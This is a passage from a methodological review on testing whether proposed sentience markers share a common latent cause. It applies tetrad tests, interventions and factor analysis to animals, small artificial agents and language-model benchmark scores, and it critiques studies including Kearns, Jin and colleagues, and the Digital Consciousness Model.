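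However, the five statements did not all predict mortality. Analysed separately, four had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a risk ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16). A low loading on this item would also lead us to expect a weak association, so comparing the risk ratios is not enough by itself. The formal test takes the loadings into account.

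With death as the outside variable and 12,135 people, the first version gave a chi-square of 57.25 with 4 degrees of freedom (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). The second version needed more than two values of Z, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt combined death with whether people had exercised at least once a week before the study. With 10,362 people, the chi-square was 141.73 with 8 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The second result does not depend on estimated loadings, but it could come from the relation between exercise and the items rather than from mortality.

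Small departures can be statistically significant in samples this large. But the near-zero association for the fifth item suggests that this departure is large enough to matter, at least to anyone who wants to know which aspects of life satisfaction predict survival.

The rejection has several possible explanations. Individual items, or whatever underlies them, might have their own effects on mortality. There might be several latent variables, or none. An outside variable might also affect one item directly. For example, older people are more likely to die, so if age influenced answers to the question about regret, the test could reject the structural interpretation even though no item affects mortality.

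VanderWeele and Vansteelandt think the scale can still be a useful summary. Dropping the fifth item might restore the right ratios for mortality, but researchers would have to check the remaining four items against other outcomes and treatments. If many such tests failed to reject the structural interpretation, that would be evidence for it but not proof.

They also point out that a treatment can change the factor structure. The four markers with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have three tetrad products, all equal to 0.168. If a random half of the systems receive a treatment that raises markers 1 and 2 by 0.6 each and does not affect the others, the covariance of markers 1 and 2 rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The tetrad product that includes this covariance rises to 0.195, while the other two stay at 0.168. AI developers could break up a cluster in this way if they began training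 some of their models on two of its markers.

### Differences between individuals and causes within one

A factor could pass all these tests in a population and still not be a cause within any individual member of it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, accept that differences in general intelligence between people can cause differences in their test scores, but deny that this tells us what caused Einstein's answers.

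Borsboom and colleagues give the example of Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, recalls how addition works, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Perception, working memory and long-term memory all contribute, but general intelligence is not a further step. They argue that if "intelligence" were shorthand for how well these steps work, it would stand for different processes in different people, since two equally intelligent people may fail the same question for different reasons.

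The statement "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" therefore compares Einstein only with other people. Height is different, because the same dimension applies within and between individuals. Platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf just as being a taller person would.

Statistical models of populations do not show which case applies. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which each person had a different model, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. A model with one or two factors fit the population data extremely well, even when most individuals had a different structure.

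In 2004 Molenaar set out when results from comparing people should agree with results from following one person over time. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, explain that this requires ergodicity, which means that every individual follows the same model and that its statistical properties do not change over time. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. The two kinds of results can conflict in typing, where faster typists make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but forcing a person to type faster produces more errors.

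Data on individuals show similar conflicts. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that fear and avoidance correlated positively across people in six samples. But within individuals, the two were uncorrelated in one subgroup, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* followed people who did cognitive tasks daily for about half a year. It interprets the within-person patterns as reflecting short-term processes, and differences between people as the cumulative result of a much longer history.

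The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objects that a latent variable cannot be a cause in a population without being a cause in at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a position on a latent scale is relative. If John's intelligence is one standard deviation above the average, researchers could bring him to the average by lowering his intelligence, or by raising the population average by the same amount without changing his. Borsboom regards the second option as logically possible but unsatisfying. It is even less suitable for sentience, because changing other animals does not make an octopus more or less sentient.

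Observing an individual over time helps only if the latent variable changes. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that arousal may vary along the same dimension within and between people, whereas a stable trait may produce no systematic variation within a person. The capacity for sentience is probably stable in a healthy adult animal, but awareness of a particular stimulus changes, and experimenters can manipulate it.

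### Interventions on one system

Intervening on one system alone shows directly what a variable does in that system. Loadings from a population may not apply there, so the version of the test that does not use them is safer. In that version, researchers apply several interventions to the same system, or one intervention at several strengths, and check whether the markers always shift in the same ratio.

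It is not enough to find that all the markers fall together. In Shea's imaginary case, suppose the local process drives the long-range one with a strength of 0.5, and every marker has a loading of 0.7 on its own process. The shifts are then:

| Intervention | Each local marker | Each long-range marker |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the local process by 1 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| Lower the long-range process by 1 | 0 | −0.70 |

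Researchers who used only the first intervention would see all six markers fall and might infer a single cause. The second intervention changes the ratio from 2:1 to 0:1, which reveals the second process. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend their theorem to several latent variables, which implies that the rank of a table like this cannot exceed the number of latent variables. This table has rank 2.

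Interventions can also distinguish models that covariances cannot. In the mutualism model with four abilities that support one another with a strength of 0.2, the covariances match those of a one-factor model with equal loadings. But lowering the limit on one ability by 1 lowers that ability by 1.25 and the other three by 0.42 each. An intervention on a single common cause would lower all four equally. If selection had produced the correlations, changing one trait in a system would not affect the others.

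### Masking and the facilitation hypothesis

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, proposes a similar experiment in animals to test the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier to exercise on it. If the hypothesis is correct, blocking conscious perception of the stimulus while leaving some unconscious perception intact should impair the whole cluster at once.

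The usual method in humans is masking. In backward masking, for example, a second image follows the first so quickly that people do not consciously see the first. Birch uses "masking" for the whole family of methods that might have this effect, including distraction. Birch selects three abilities that conscious perception seems to facilitate in humans:

- **Trace conditioning with accurate timing.** People learn not only to expect the puff of air after the tone but also to blink at the right moment. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people who were unaware of the relation between tone and puff did not learn this.
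- **Rapid reversal learning.** People learn that a cue predicts where a target will appear, then adapt when the relation reverses. In a 2018 experiment, people did this within 100 trials if they consciously saw the cues, but not if the cues were masked.
- **Cross-modal learning.** People learn associations between different senses, such as a sound and a sight. The evidence here is mixed. A 2018 study reported that people learned associations between sounds and images they perceived unconsciously, but Birch suspects that some of them consciously heard the sounds without recognising the words.

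To apply the hypothesis to bees, researchers would first have to show that bees have these abilities. They would then look for a masking procedure that switches off one of them, and test whether it also switches off the other two but spares simpler abilities, such as delay conditioning and learning within one sense. Finally, they would compare species to see whether the abilities tend to evolve together.

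Bees cannot report whether a mask has blocked conscious perception. Birch argues that if one procedure selectively removes the whole cluster of abilities, that is evidence both that the procedure blocks conscious perception and that the abilities depend on conscious perception.

In 2020 the evidence on bees was incomplete. Honey bees could associate an odour with sugar that arrived about five seconds later, but nobody had shown that they learned the interval. Bumblebees could time intervals of 6, 12 and 36 seconds between two rewards, though this was not trace conditioning. Bees could clearly learn reversals in fewer than 100 trials. Bumblebees trained on a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped visual patterns, which suggests some transfer between senses. Birch wrote that the effect of masking on these abilities remained unexplored, and did not take a position on whether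 bees are conscious.

Even a positive result could be explained another way, because a mask might weaken the signal from the stimulus and make the harder tasks fail first. The spared abilities in Birch's design do not fully exclude this, because they are less demanding than the ones in the cluster. Researchers could add a control task that is as hard as those in the cluster but does not depend on consciousness in humans. They could also compare masking with making the stimulus fainter. If both impaired all the tasks in the same ratios, signal strength would be enough to explain the results.

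### Removing parts from artificial agents

Experimenters can make much more precise changes to software than to a bee. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small artificial agents with components based on theories of consciousness, then removed or reduced these components and measured the effects. The agents moved around a simple grid and learned by imitating a program that already took the right actions. Phua states that the agents are not conscious.

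There were four kinds of agent. The first reacted only to what was in front of it, and the second also had a memory. The third added a four-slot workspace, which made stored information available to the part that chose actions. The workspace represents global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The fourth also had a self-model, which summarised the agent's internal state and produced its confidence ratings. The self-model represents higher-order theories, according to which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it.

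Removing the self-model affected two markers differently. Across 20 separately trained agents, task accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it, but the chance that an agent was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level of guessing. Removing the workspace but keeping the self-model also reduced this measure to chance, at 0.49.

In a second task, agents with a workspace had to remember two cues and report them at different times. Phua measured four markers as the number of workspace slots fell. The broadcast index measures how widely information is shared across slots, and ignition sharpness measures how suddenly workspace activity rises. For the last marker, a simple decoder tried to read the stimulus from the agent's internal state while the agent was not allowed to report, and Phua measured how much better it did than a shuffled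 baseline. Phua used only five agents per setting for this marker, against 20 for the others.

| | 4 slots | 2 slots | No workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0 by definition |
| Ignition sharpness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Decoding above baseline | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.12 |

All four markers collapsed without a workspace, but at half capacity they had fallen by different shares of their total drop. If one latent variable had linear effects on all of them, those shares would have been equal. Correct reports had completed about 72% of their drop, the broadcast index 95% and ignition sharpness 60%, while decoding had not fallen at all. These differences do not establish separate causes, because decoding was already near its maximum and a curved relation to a single cause could explain why it stayed there. The estimates of ignition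 sharpness are also imprecise.

A fifth marker moved in the opposite direction to the one expected. In humans, a magnetic pulse produces a more complex response in a conscious brain than in an unconscious one. Phua measured a rough equivalent by injecting noise into the agents and checking how much their later activity could be compressed. Complexity was 0.33 in agents with a workspace but 0.84 and 0.78 in the two simpler kinds. Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes activity more uniform, and that disorganised failures can look complex. A marker that works in brains may therefore have the opposite relation to the same kind of mechanism in software.

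The self-model agents were also more robust to noise. Noise equal to about 4% of the signal cut the accuracy of workspace agents to 75%, while agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was 50% of the signal. They remained robust after Phua switched off the self-model, so the self-model's activity at the time cannot fully explain the difference.

Phua's design partly guaranteed the two main collapses. In the second task, the cues reached the agent only through the workspace, so an agent without one had no information about the answers. In the first, confidence ratings came only from the self-model, while actions bypassed it. Replacing the self-model's output with zeros was therefore bound to make confidence uninformative and leave actions almost unchanged. Phua calls this a double dissociation, but that would also require a change that impaired the task and spared confidence.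 The half-capacity results and the reversed complexity measure are more informative because the wiring did not determine them.

The report also gives the difference between four slots and two inconsistently, as 9.70 standard deviations in one place and 1.65 in another. The reported averages and spreads fit the larger figure. Phua's agents were tiny, performed simple tasks and were trained directly to judge whether their own answers were correct, so they may be weak evidence about systems that acquire such abilities without being designed to have them.

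### Interventions in a language model

Phua leaves language models to future work, but the same reasoning applies to them. Researchers could intervene by retraining a model, removing components, or altering its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

Retraining is the least selective intervention. Suppose researchers train a model to give better confidence ratings, and its score on a meta-memory test rises but no other marker changes. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the structural interpretation, because something has affected one marker without going through the latent variable. But almost any test score can be trained directly, so the result would not show that the markers lacked a common cause before training. A more informative result would be if training on one marker also changed others that the training data did not cover, in the ratios that a single cause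 predicts.

Researchers can remove a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value. Unlike Phua's agents, a language model has no part built to be a workspace or a self-model, so researchers would first need evidence about what a component does. One component may have several functions, and others may compensate for its loss. Researchers should therefore remove other components of similar size to check whether any comparable damage would have the same effect.

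Altering activations is the most convenient method for testing ratios, because researchers can vary the strength. They first look for a pattern of activations that seems to represent the proposed latent variable, using different material from the marker tests. Then they add or subtract multiples of this pattern while the model runs. If a small multiple lowers two markers by 0.4 and 0.2, and a larger one lowers the first by 0.7, the second should fall by 0.35. The markers have to respond linearly to the latent variable, but the latent variable does not have to respond linearly to the size of the multiple.

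Researchers would need to include tasks unrelated to sentience, such as arithmetic. If performance on these tasks deteriorated along with the markers, general capability or damage to the model would be a more likely explanation than a specific common cause. Researchers would also need to intervene at several points in the model, since an early intervention could affect two separate causes together, as in Shea's case.

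Language models have a large advantage over animals for this purpose because researchers can run identical copies with and without the change, on the same questions, so stable differences between systems cancel out. This makes the effect inside one model much easier to measure than an average effect across many. Another model with a different design or training history may have a different causal structure.

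## One factor or several in the benchmark scores of language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Public leaderboards list benchmark scores for thousands of language models, so they already provide a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. These benchmarks measure abilities, such as solving mathematics problems, not sentience. Researchers report between one and five latent variables behind the scores, but most of their methods cannot show whether any of these variables is a cause.

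### The early factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its simplicity, suggested three factors. Burnell and colleagues interpret these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors explained 82% of the variance, and their correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. A Bayesian analysis that estimates the number of factors from the data also found three.

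The three-factor model fitted poorly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually accept at most 0.10. The sample was also narrow, since 21 of the 29 models came from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04, so this factor may largely describe how those two differed from the rest.

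Burnell and colleagues also published the correlations between tasks, which makes a tetrad test possible. Take TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday situations):

| Pairing | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA with GSM8K, MMLU with HellaSwag | 0.92 × 0.64 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA with MMLU, GSM8K with HellaSwag | 0.74 × 0.50 | 0.370 |
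| TruthfulQA with HellaSwag, MMLU with GSM8K | 0.30 × 0.85 | 0.255 |

A single cause would make the products equal. The gap between the largest and the smallest is about three standard errors by Wishart's formula. But this is one of 17,550 sets of four, picked for its contrast, and the formula is unreliable for 29 related models. The result is therefore only weak evidence of more than one cause.

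Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. If it acted only through a single latent variable that raised scores on both kinds of task, both correlations would have the same sign. So either there is more than one latent variable, or instruction tuning affects some tasks directly. Direct effects are plausible because this training moves a model away from plain next-word prediction.

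In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones using a clustering algorithm and judgement. They assigned the tests to abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable factor model that way. They then found a two-factor model that fitted acceptably (RMSEA 0.089). Its general factor influenced every test, with an average loading of 0.81, and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The second factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

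This arrangement resembles a bifactor model with only one group cause. Ilić and Gignac arrived at it after their planned models failed, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

### Principal components and common causes

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis, a method for compressing a table of scores, to the results of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. Base models have not yet had further training for particular uses. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to another, for weights of a fixed overall size. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first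 three about 97%.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses principal components of benchmark scores for prediction. Within each model family studied, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions, using only weaker models and simpler benchmarks. These predictions work whether or not the components correspond to causes.

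A one-factor model, in which a common cause produces the scores, is incompatible with most patterns of covariances, so a tetrad test can reject it. Principal components are calculated from the scores and can't be tested this way, because every table of scores has a first component and the full set of components reproduces any covariances exactly.

Nor does a large first component point to a common cause. In the mutualism example with four abilities, every pair correlates at 0.67 although no latent variable exists. The first component of those abilities explains

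(1 + 3 × 0.67) / 4 = 75% of the variance.

Factor models and principal components also differ in how they handle noise. Kearns points out that using components as measures of ability amounts to assuming a factor model without noise. If a language model loses marks because a benchmark phrases its instructions oddly, principal components treat the loss as part of the model's ability, while a factor model can treat it as noise in that benchmark. To see whether this affects predictions, Kearns left out each of 19 tests in turn and predicted how the best 20% of models scored on it. A factor model that also used model size had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components. It did better on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

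Percentages of variance from principal component analysis and factor analysis are not comparable. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested language models on eight kinds of task in Danish, such as questions from the Danish citizenship test. Their first principal component explained 75% of the variance, but they report that a single factor explained 95%. The 95% is probably a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common, which excludes the noise in each task.

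### One factor in 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which cover skills including science, mathematics, programming, handling long documents and following instructions. They used principal axis factoring, which, unlike principal component analysis, separates shared variance from noise. They found one factor, with loadings from 0.768 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The squared loadings average 0.75, so the factor explains 75% of the variance in scores.

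Haznitrama and colleagues chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. The method uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each principal component explains. With ten standardised benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to ten, and a component with an eigenvalue of 1 explains as much variance as one benchmark. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

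Two correlated causes could produce the same result. Suppose that five benchmarks depend on one ability and five on another, each benchmark has a loading of 0.89 on its ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.9. Benchmarks of the same ability then correlate at 0.79, and benchmarks of different abilities at 0.71. A single factor extracted from these correlations explains 75% of the variance, as in the real data.

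The two largest eigenvalues in this example are 7.73 and 0.60. In random tables the second-largest eigenvalue is above 1, so Horn's original version of parallel analysis would keep one factor, however many models researchers tested. With two groups of five benchmarks, Horn's version can detect the second ability only if the two abilities correlate below 0.8. Some later versions adjust the eigenvalues for noise and are more sensitive.

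A tetrad test can distinguish one factor from two. For two benchmarks of each ability, one tetrad product is 0.627 and the other two are 0.508. With 156 independent models, the difference of 0.119 is about three standard errors from zero. If many of the models come from the same families, the effective sample size is smaller and the test is weaker. The loadings and the percentage of variance therefore show that the ten benchmarks overlap heavily, but not that they have one cause.

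Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The card-sorting test resembles rapid reversal learning, one of the abilities in Birch's proposed cluster for animals. The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their score on the image version of the pattern test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Adding such tests to the usual benchmarks might reveal a second factor. Ten models are too few to tell, because with so small a sample an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.7.

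### Model size

Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so a general factor might only reflect size. Burnell and colleagues found that all three of their factors correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The correlations were 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Kearns argues that earlier factor models went wrong by leaving size out, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

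Kearns analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The tests include solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary linear model, one of the five had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tests and accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. The language models' size explained 47% of the variation in this factor.

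Kearns then allowed model size to influence the factors and fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

The results do not support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The curve alone was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. These shares also depend on how the software rotates the factors.

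Kearns also removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicts. The average correlation between tests then fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a total of 19, so size explains some of the overlap between tests but leaves most of it. Parallel analysis of the remaining variation suggested six factors instead of five. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale, though, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

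Size can also serve as an outside variable of the kind VanderWeele and Vansteelandt use. In Kearns's model, size is allowed to affect the scores only through the five factors. This model has 14 more constraints than the one without size, and its chi-square is 2,127 rather than 1,547, a far larger increase than chance would produce in independent data. Size therefore seems to affect some tests in ways the five factors do not capture. Kearns prefers the model with size because it does better on two criteria that balance fit against complexity. But the model can do better on those criteria because it uses size to predict the scores, and size can help predict them even if it does not act only through the factors.

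A general factor could be a common cause of the scores even if it depended entirely on model size. Size could increase a general ability, which in turn improves every score. The general factor would be unnecessary only if size influenced each score separately. Kearns states that the analysis gives no rigorous basis for causal conclusions.

### Shared base models

Most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were made by fine-tuning (further training) one of a few base models. This shared ancestry can produce a factor by itself. Suppose half the models come from one base model and half from another. Among models with the same base, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but models from the second base score 2 points higher on average on each benchmark. Across the whole leaderboard, every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.5 and every tetrad difference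 is zero, with the base model as the latent variable.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause that researchers must control for. They used the same version of the leaderboard as Kearns, but analysed each model's overall scores on six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, the first three principal components explained 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance.

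Jin and colleagues then identified the base models of 3,360 systems and repeated the analysis for each of the eight most common base models. For five of these, the first three components spanned almost the same space. For Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, they spanned clearly different spaces. A factor structure that holds for one family of models may therefore fail for another. The researchers also hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them from the remaining data. The estimates were more accurate when they used data only from models with that base rather than from the whole leaderboard.

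Unlike the other studies, theirs tries to find how the latent abilities influence one another. It relies on three main assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few latent abilities, with the same weights for every base model and no separate noise.
- The abilities influence one another linearly and without loops. The causal graph is the same for every base model, but the strengths of its arrows can differ.
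- Each ability also has a source of variation of its own, such as differences in fine-tuning. These sources are independent of one another and not normally distributed.

The algorithm analyses the models derived from each base model separately and finds combinations of benchmark scores that are statistically independent, which serve as estimates of the sources. It then looks for an ordering in which the first ability depends only on its own source, the second on its own source and the first ability, and so on. The same formula for calculating abilities from scores must work for every base model, which narrows down the possible formulas because the strengths of the arrows differ between base models.

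Jin and colleagues set the number of abilities at three based on the principal components. The solution fitted best when they used two Llama and two Qwen2.5 base models and left out Qwen2-7B, the fifth model in the group of similar models. In this solution, a general ability influences instruction following, and both influence mathematical ability.

The labels on the abilities are less certain than they appear in the graph. Even with perfect data, the algorithm can identify each ability only up to a mixture with the abilities before it in the order. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched single benchmarks. The factor labelled mathematical ability is almost identical to the score on one mathematics benchmark, so it has in effect only one marker, and it cannot be distinguished from performance on that test using these data.

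In a companion blog post with the same title, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) added two smaller base models to the analysis. With these models included, the general ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. They conclude that the link from the general ability to instruction following is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the link from instruction following to mathematics.

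Jin and colleagues also tested the link to mathematics with an intervention. They fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples from the instruction-following benchmark and measured the accuracy of each before and after:

| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
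| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.12 |

Mathematics improved slightly in the two Qwen models and not in the others. Jin and colleagues regard the experiment as support for the causal link and expected a weaker effect in Llama models. But the Llama model gained more than twice as much in instruction following as the 7B Qwen model, and its mathematics score did not improve. The leaderboard also contains many instruction-tuned versions of the four base models. The versions not specialised in mathematics had average mathematics scores 0.04 to 0.26 higher than those of the base models, but their training may have covered many kinds of material, possibly including mathematics. The evidence for the link is therefore limited to the Qwen models, where the effect is small.

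Among these studies, only Jin and colleagues' experiment tests a causal claim by changing a model. The factor analyses summarise correlations, and Ruan and colleagues' components predict scores. But the experiment tests whether one ability influences another, so it does not show that a single ability lies behind all the benchmarks.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
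|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor and one other |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Three components, 97% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | Five factors |
| Jin and colleagues | 3,360 with known base models; four bases in the final graph | 6 | Causal representation learning | Three linked abilities |
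| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor |

The choice of tests alone can change how many factors an analysis finds. Kearns used the same leaderboard as Jin and colleagues, but all 19 of Kearns's tests came from BIG-Bench Hard, which supplied only one of the six scores in the other study. Detecting sarcasm and tracking objects can appear as separate factors in Kearns's data, but the differences between them disappear when the leaderboard averages the tests into one score. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor because HELM includes several tests of next-word prediction, which most other collections leave out. They note that the result of any factor analysis depends on the tasks in it.

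The number of benchmarks also limits how many factors researchers can test for. Six benchmarks have 15 correlations, and an ordinary three-factor model has enough free loadings to fit all 15, so a good fit would not be evidence for three factors. Jin and colleagues need the differences between base models to test for three or more factors with six benchmarks.

The range of models matters because different abilities correlate more strongly when the models vary widely in scale. Suppose each of two abilities is the sum of a model's scale and its own independent part. If the variance of scale is nine times that of each independent part, the abilities correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In a sample of models closer in scale, where the variance of scale only equals that of each independent part, they correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With five benchmarks per ability, parallel analysis would find one factor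 in the first sample and, given enough models, two in the second, even though the causes are the same in both.

Near-duplicate models give popular base models more weight. If hundreds of people fine-tune the same base model, its particular strengths and weaknesses count hundreds of times and can look like a latent ability. Ilić and Gignac removed about 85% of their models as redundant, whereas Kearns removed only the 181 with incomplete results. Removing near-duplicates reduces the problem but doesn't make the remaining models independent, since they may still share a base model or training data. A full analysis would have to correct for this shared ancestry.

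The rules for counting factors use different criteria. The Hull method balances fit against simplicity, parallel analysis keeps the components that explain more variance than expected by chance, and a threshold such as 95% keeps as many components as are needed to explain that share of the variance. If Jin and colleagues' six benchmarks all had equal variance, components explaining 76%, 15% and 6% would have eigenvalues of 4.56, 0.90 and 0.36. The 95% threshold would then keep three, and parallel analysis would keep one.

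## Running the tests on sentience markers in AI models

Nobody has compiled a table of sentience markers comparable to the benchmark leaderboards. No published study appears to have run a tetrad test, a local independence test or FCI on such markers in AI models. The closest work is expert ratings of a few systems and experiments that measure a few markers in one to several dozen models.

### Expert ratings

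*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* has the longest list of markers, with 206. They range from being made of carbon-based molecules to solving abstract visual puzzles. Each rating is an estimate of the probability that a system has a given marker. The ratings cover four systems: humans, chickens, ELIZA (a simple 1960s chatbot), and "2024 LLMs", a single entry for the leading language models of that time. Sixteen experts rated the language models, though only six answered every question. Two experts rated chickens, and the researchers rated humans and ELIZA themselves.

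The model uses the markers as evidence for about 70 narrow features, which are evidence for 20 broader features, which in turn are evidence for consciousness according to 13 perspectives. Starting from a one-in-six probability of consciousness for every system, it gives 0.85 for humans, 0.47 for chickens, 0.08 for the language models and 0.006 for ELIZA. The researchers warn against taking these figures literally, because the results depend heavily on the starting probability.

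The calculation assumes local independence at every level, for example among the markers of a single feature. The researchers call this unrealistic because many markers share a common cause. They warn that the assumption could lead to counting the same evidence twice, and suggest future versions could include correlations among features or markers.

Their data cannot supply those correlations. Four systems can differ along at most three independent dimensions, however many markers the experts rate, and some of those differences separate animals from software. The model also runs on hundreds of simulated sets of yes/no values, but these do not enlarge the sample. The software draws each value separately from the experts' probabilities, so any two markers of the same system are statistically independent.

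Chandaria and colleagues reduce the double counting by merging markers that several theories share, which leaves seven at the level of information processing. One of these, the widespread integration of information, is relevant to five theories. Some definitions still overlap. For example, "meta-modelling" includes having a model of oneself, which is also a separate marker. Ratings of the two would correlate because of the wording, and an algorithm that looks for pure markers might have to discard one.

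Chandaria and colleagues mostly assess current language models as a group. Nearly all of these models process text in a single pass from input to output, so they would score about the same on any marker that depends on this design. A marker with the same value in every model has zero covariance with every other marker, so it contributes nothing to the tests.

The expert who rates the markers can also give the ratings a common cause. One marker in the Digital Consciousness Model is whether a system has consistent preferences, and the answer depends partly on what the expert thinks a preference is. Suppose the true markers are unrelated, but the expert's general opinion of each system affects every rating with a loading of 0.6. Every pair of ratings then correlates at 0.36 and every tetrad difference vanishes, because the expert's opinion is the single latent cause.

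Hiding the systems' names may help keep evaluators' existing opinions of them from affecting the scores. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 survey, describes forthcoming work by Cameron Berg and Patrick Butlin in which language models score anonymous descriptions of systems from one to ten on markers from six theories. This method could produce ratings for hundreds of systems. However, an evaluator that scores all the markers for one system could still form a general opinion from the description. It would be safer to give each marker to a different evaluator, so that no single evaluator's opinion could create a correlation between two markers.

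### Experiments on several models

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but many of the markers they measure hardly vary. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to focus on their own focusing and then asked about their present experience. Five models reported an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did so in 96% and 66% of trials. When asked the question without this instruction, six of the seven never reported an experience.

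Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked more than a hundred questions of models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently denied being sentient. So depending on the prompt, this marker is either almost always present or almost always absent, and in both cases we can learn little from it about how models differ.

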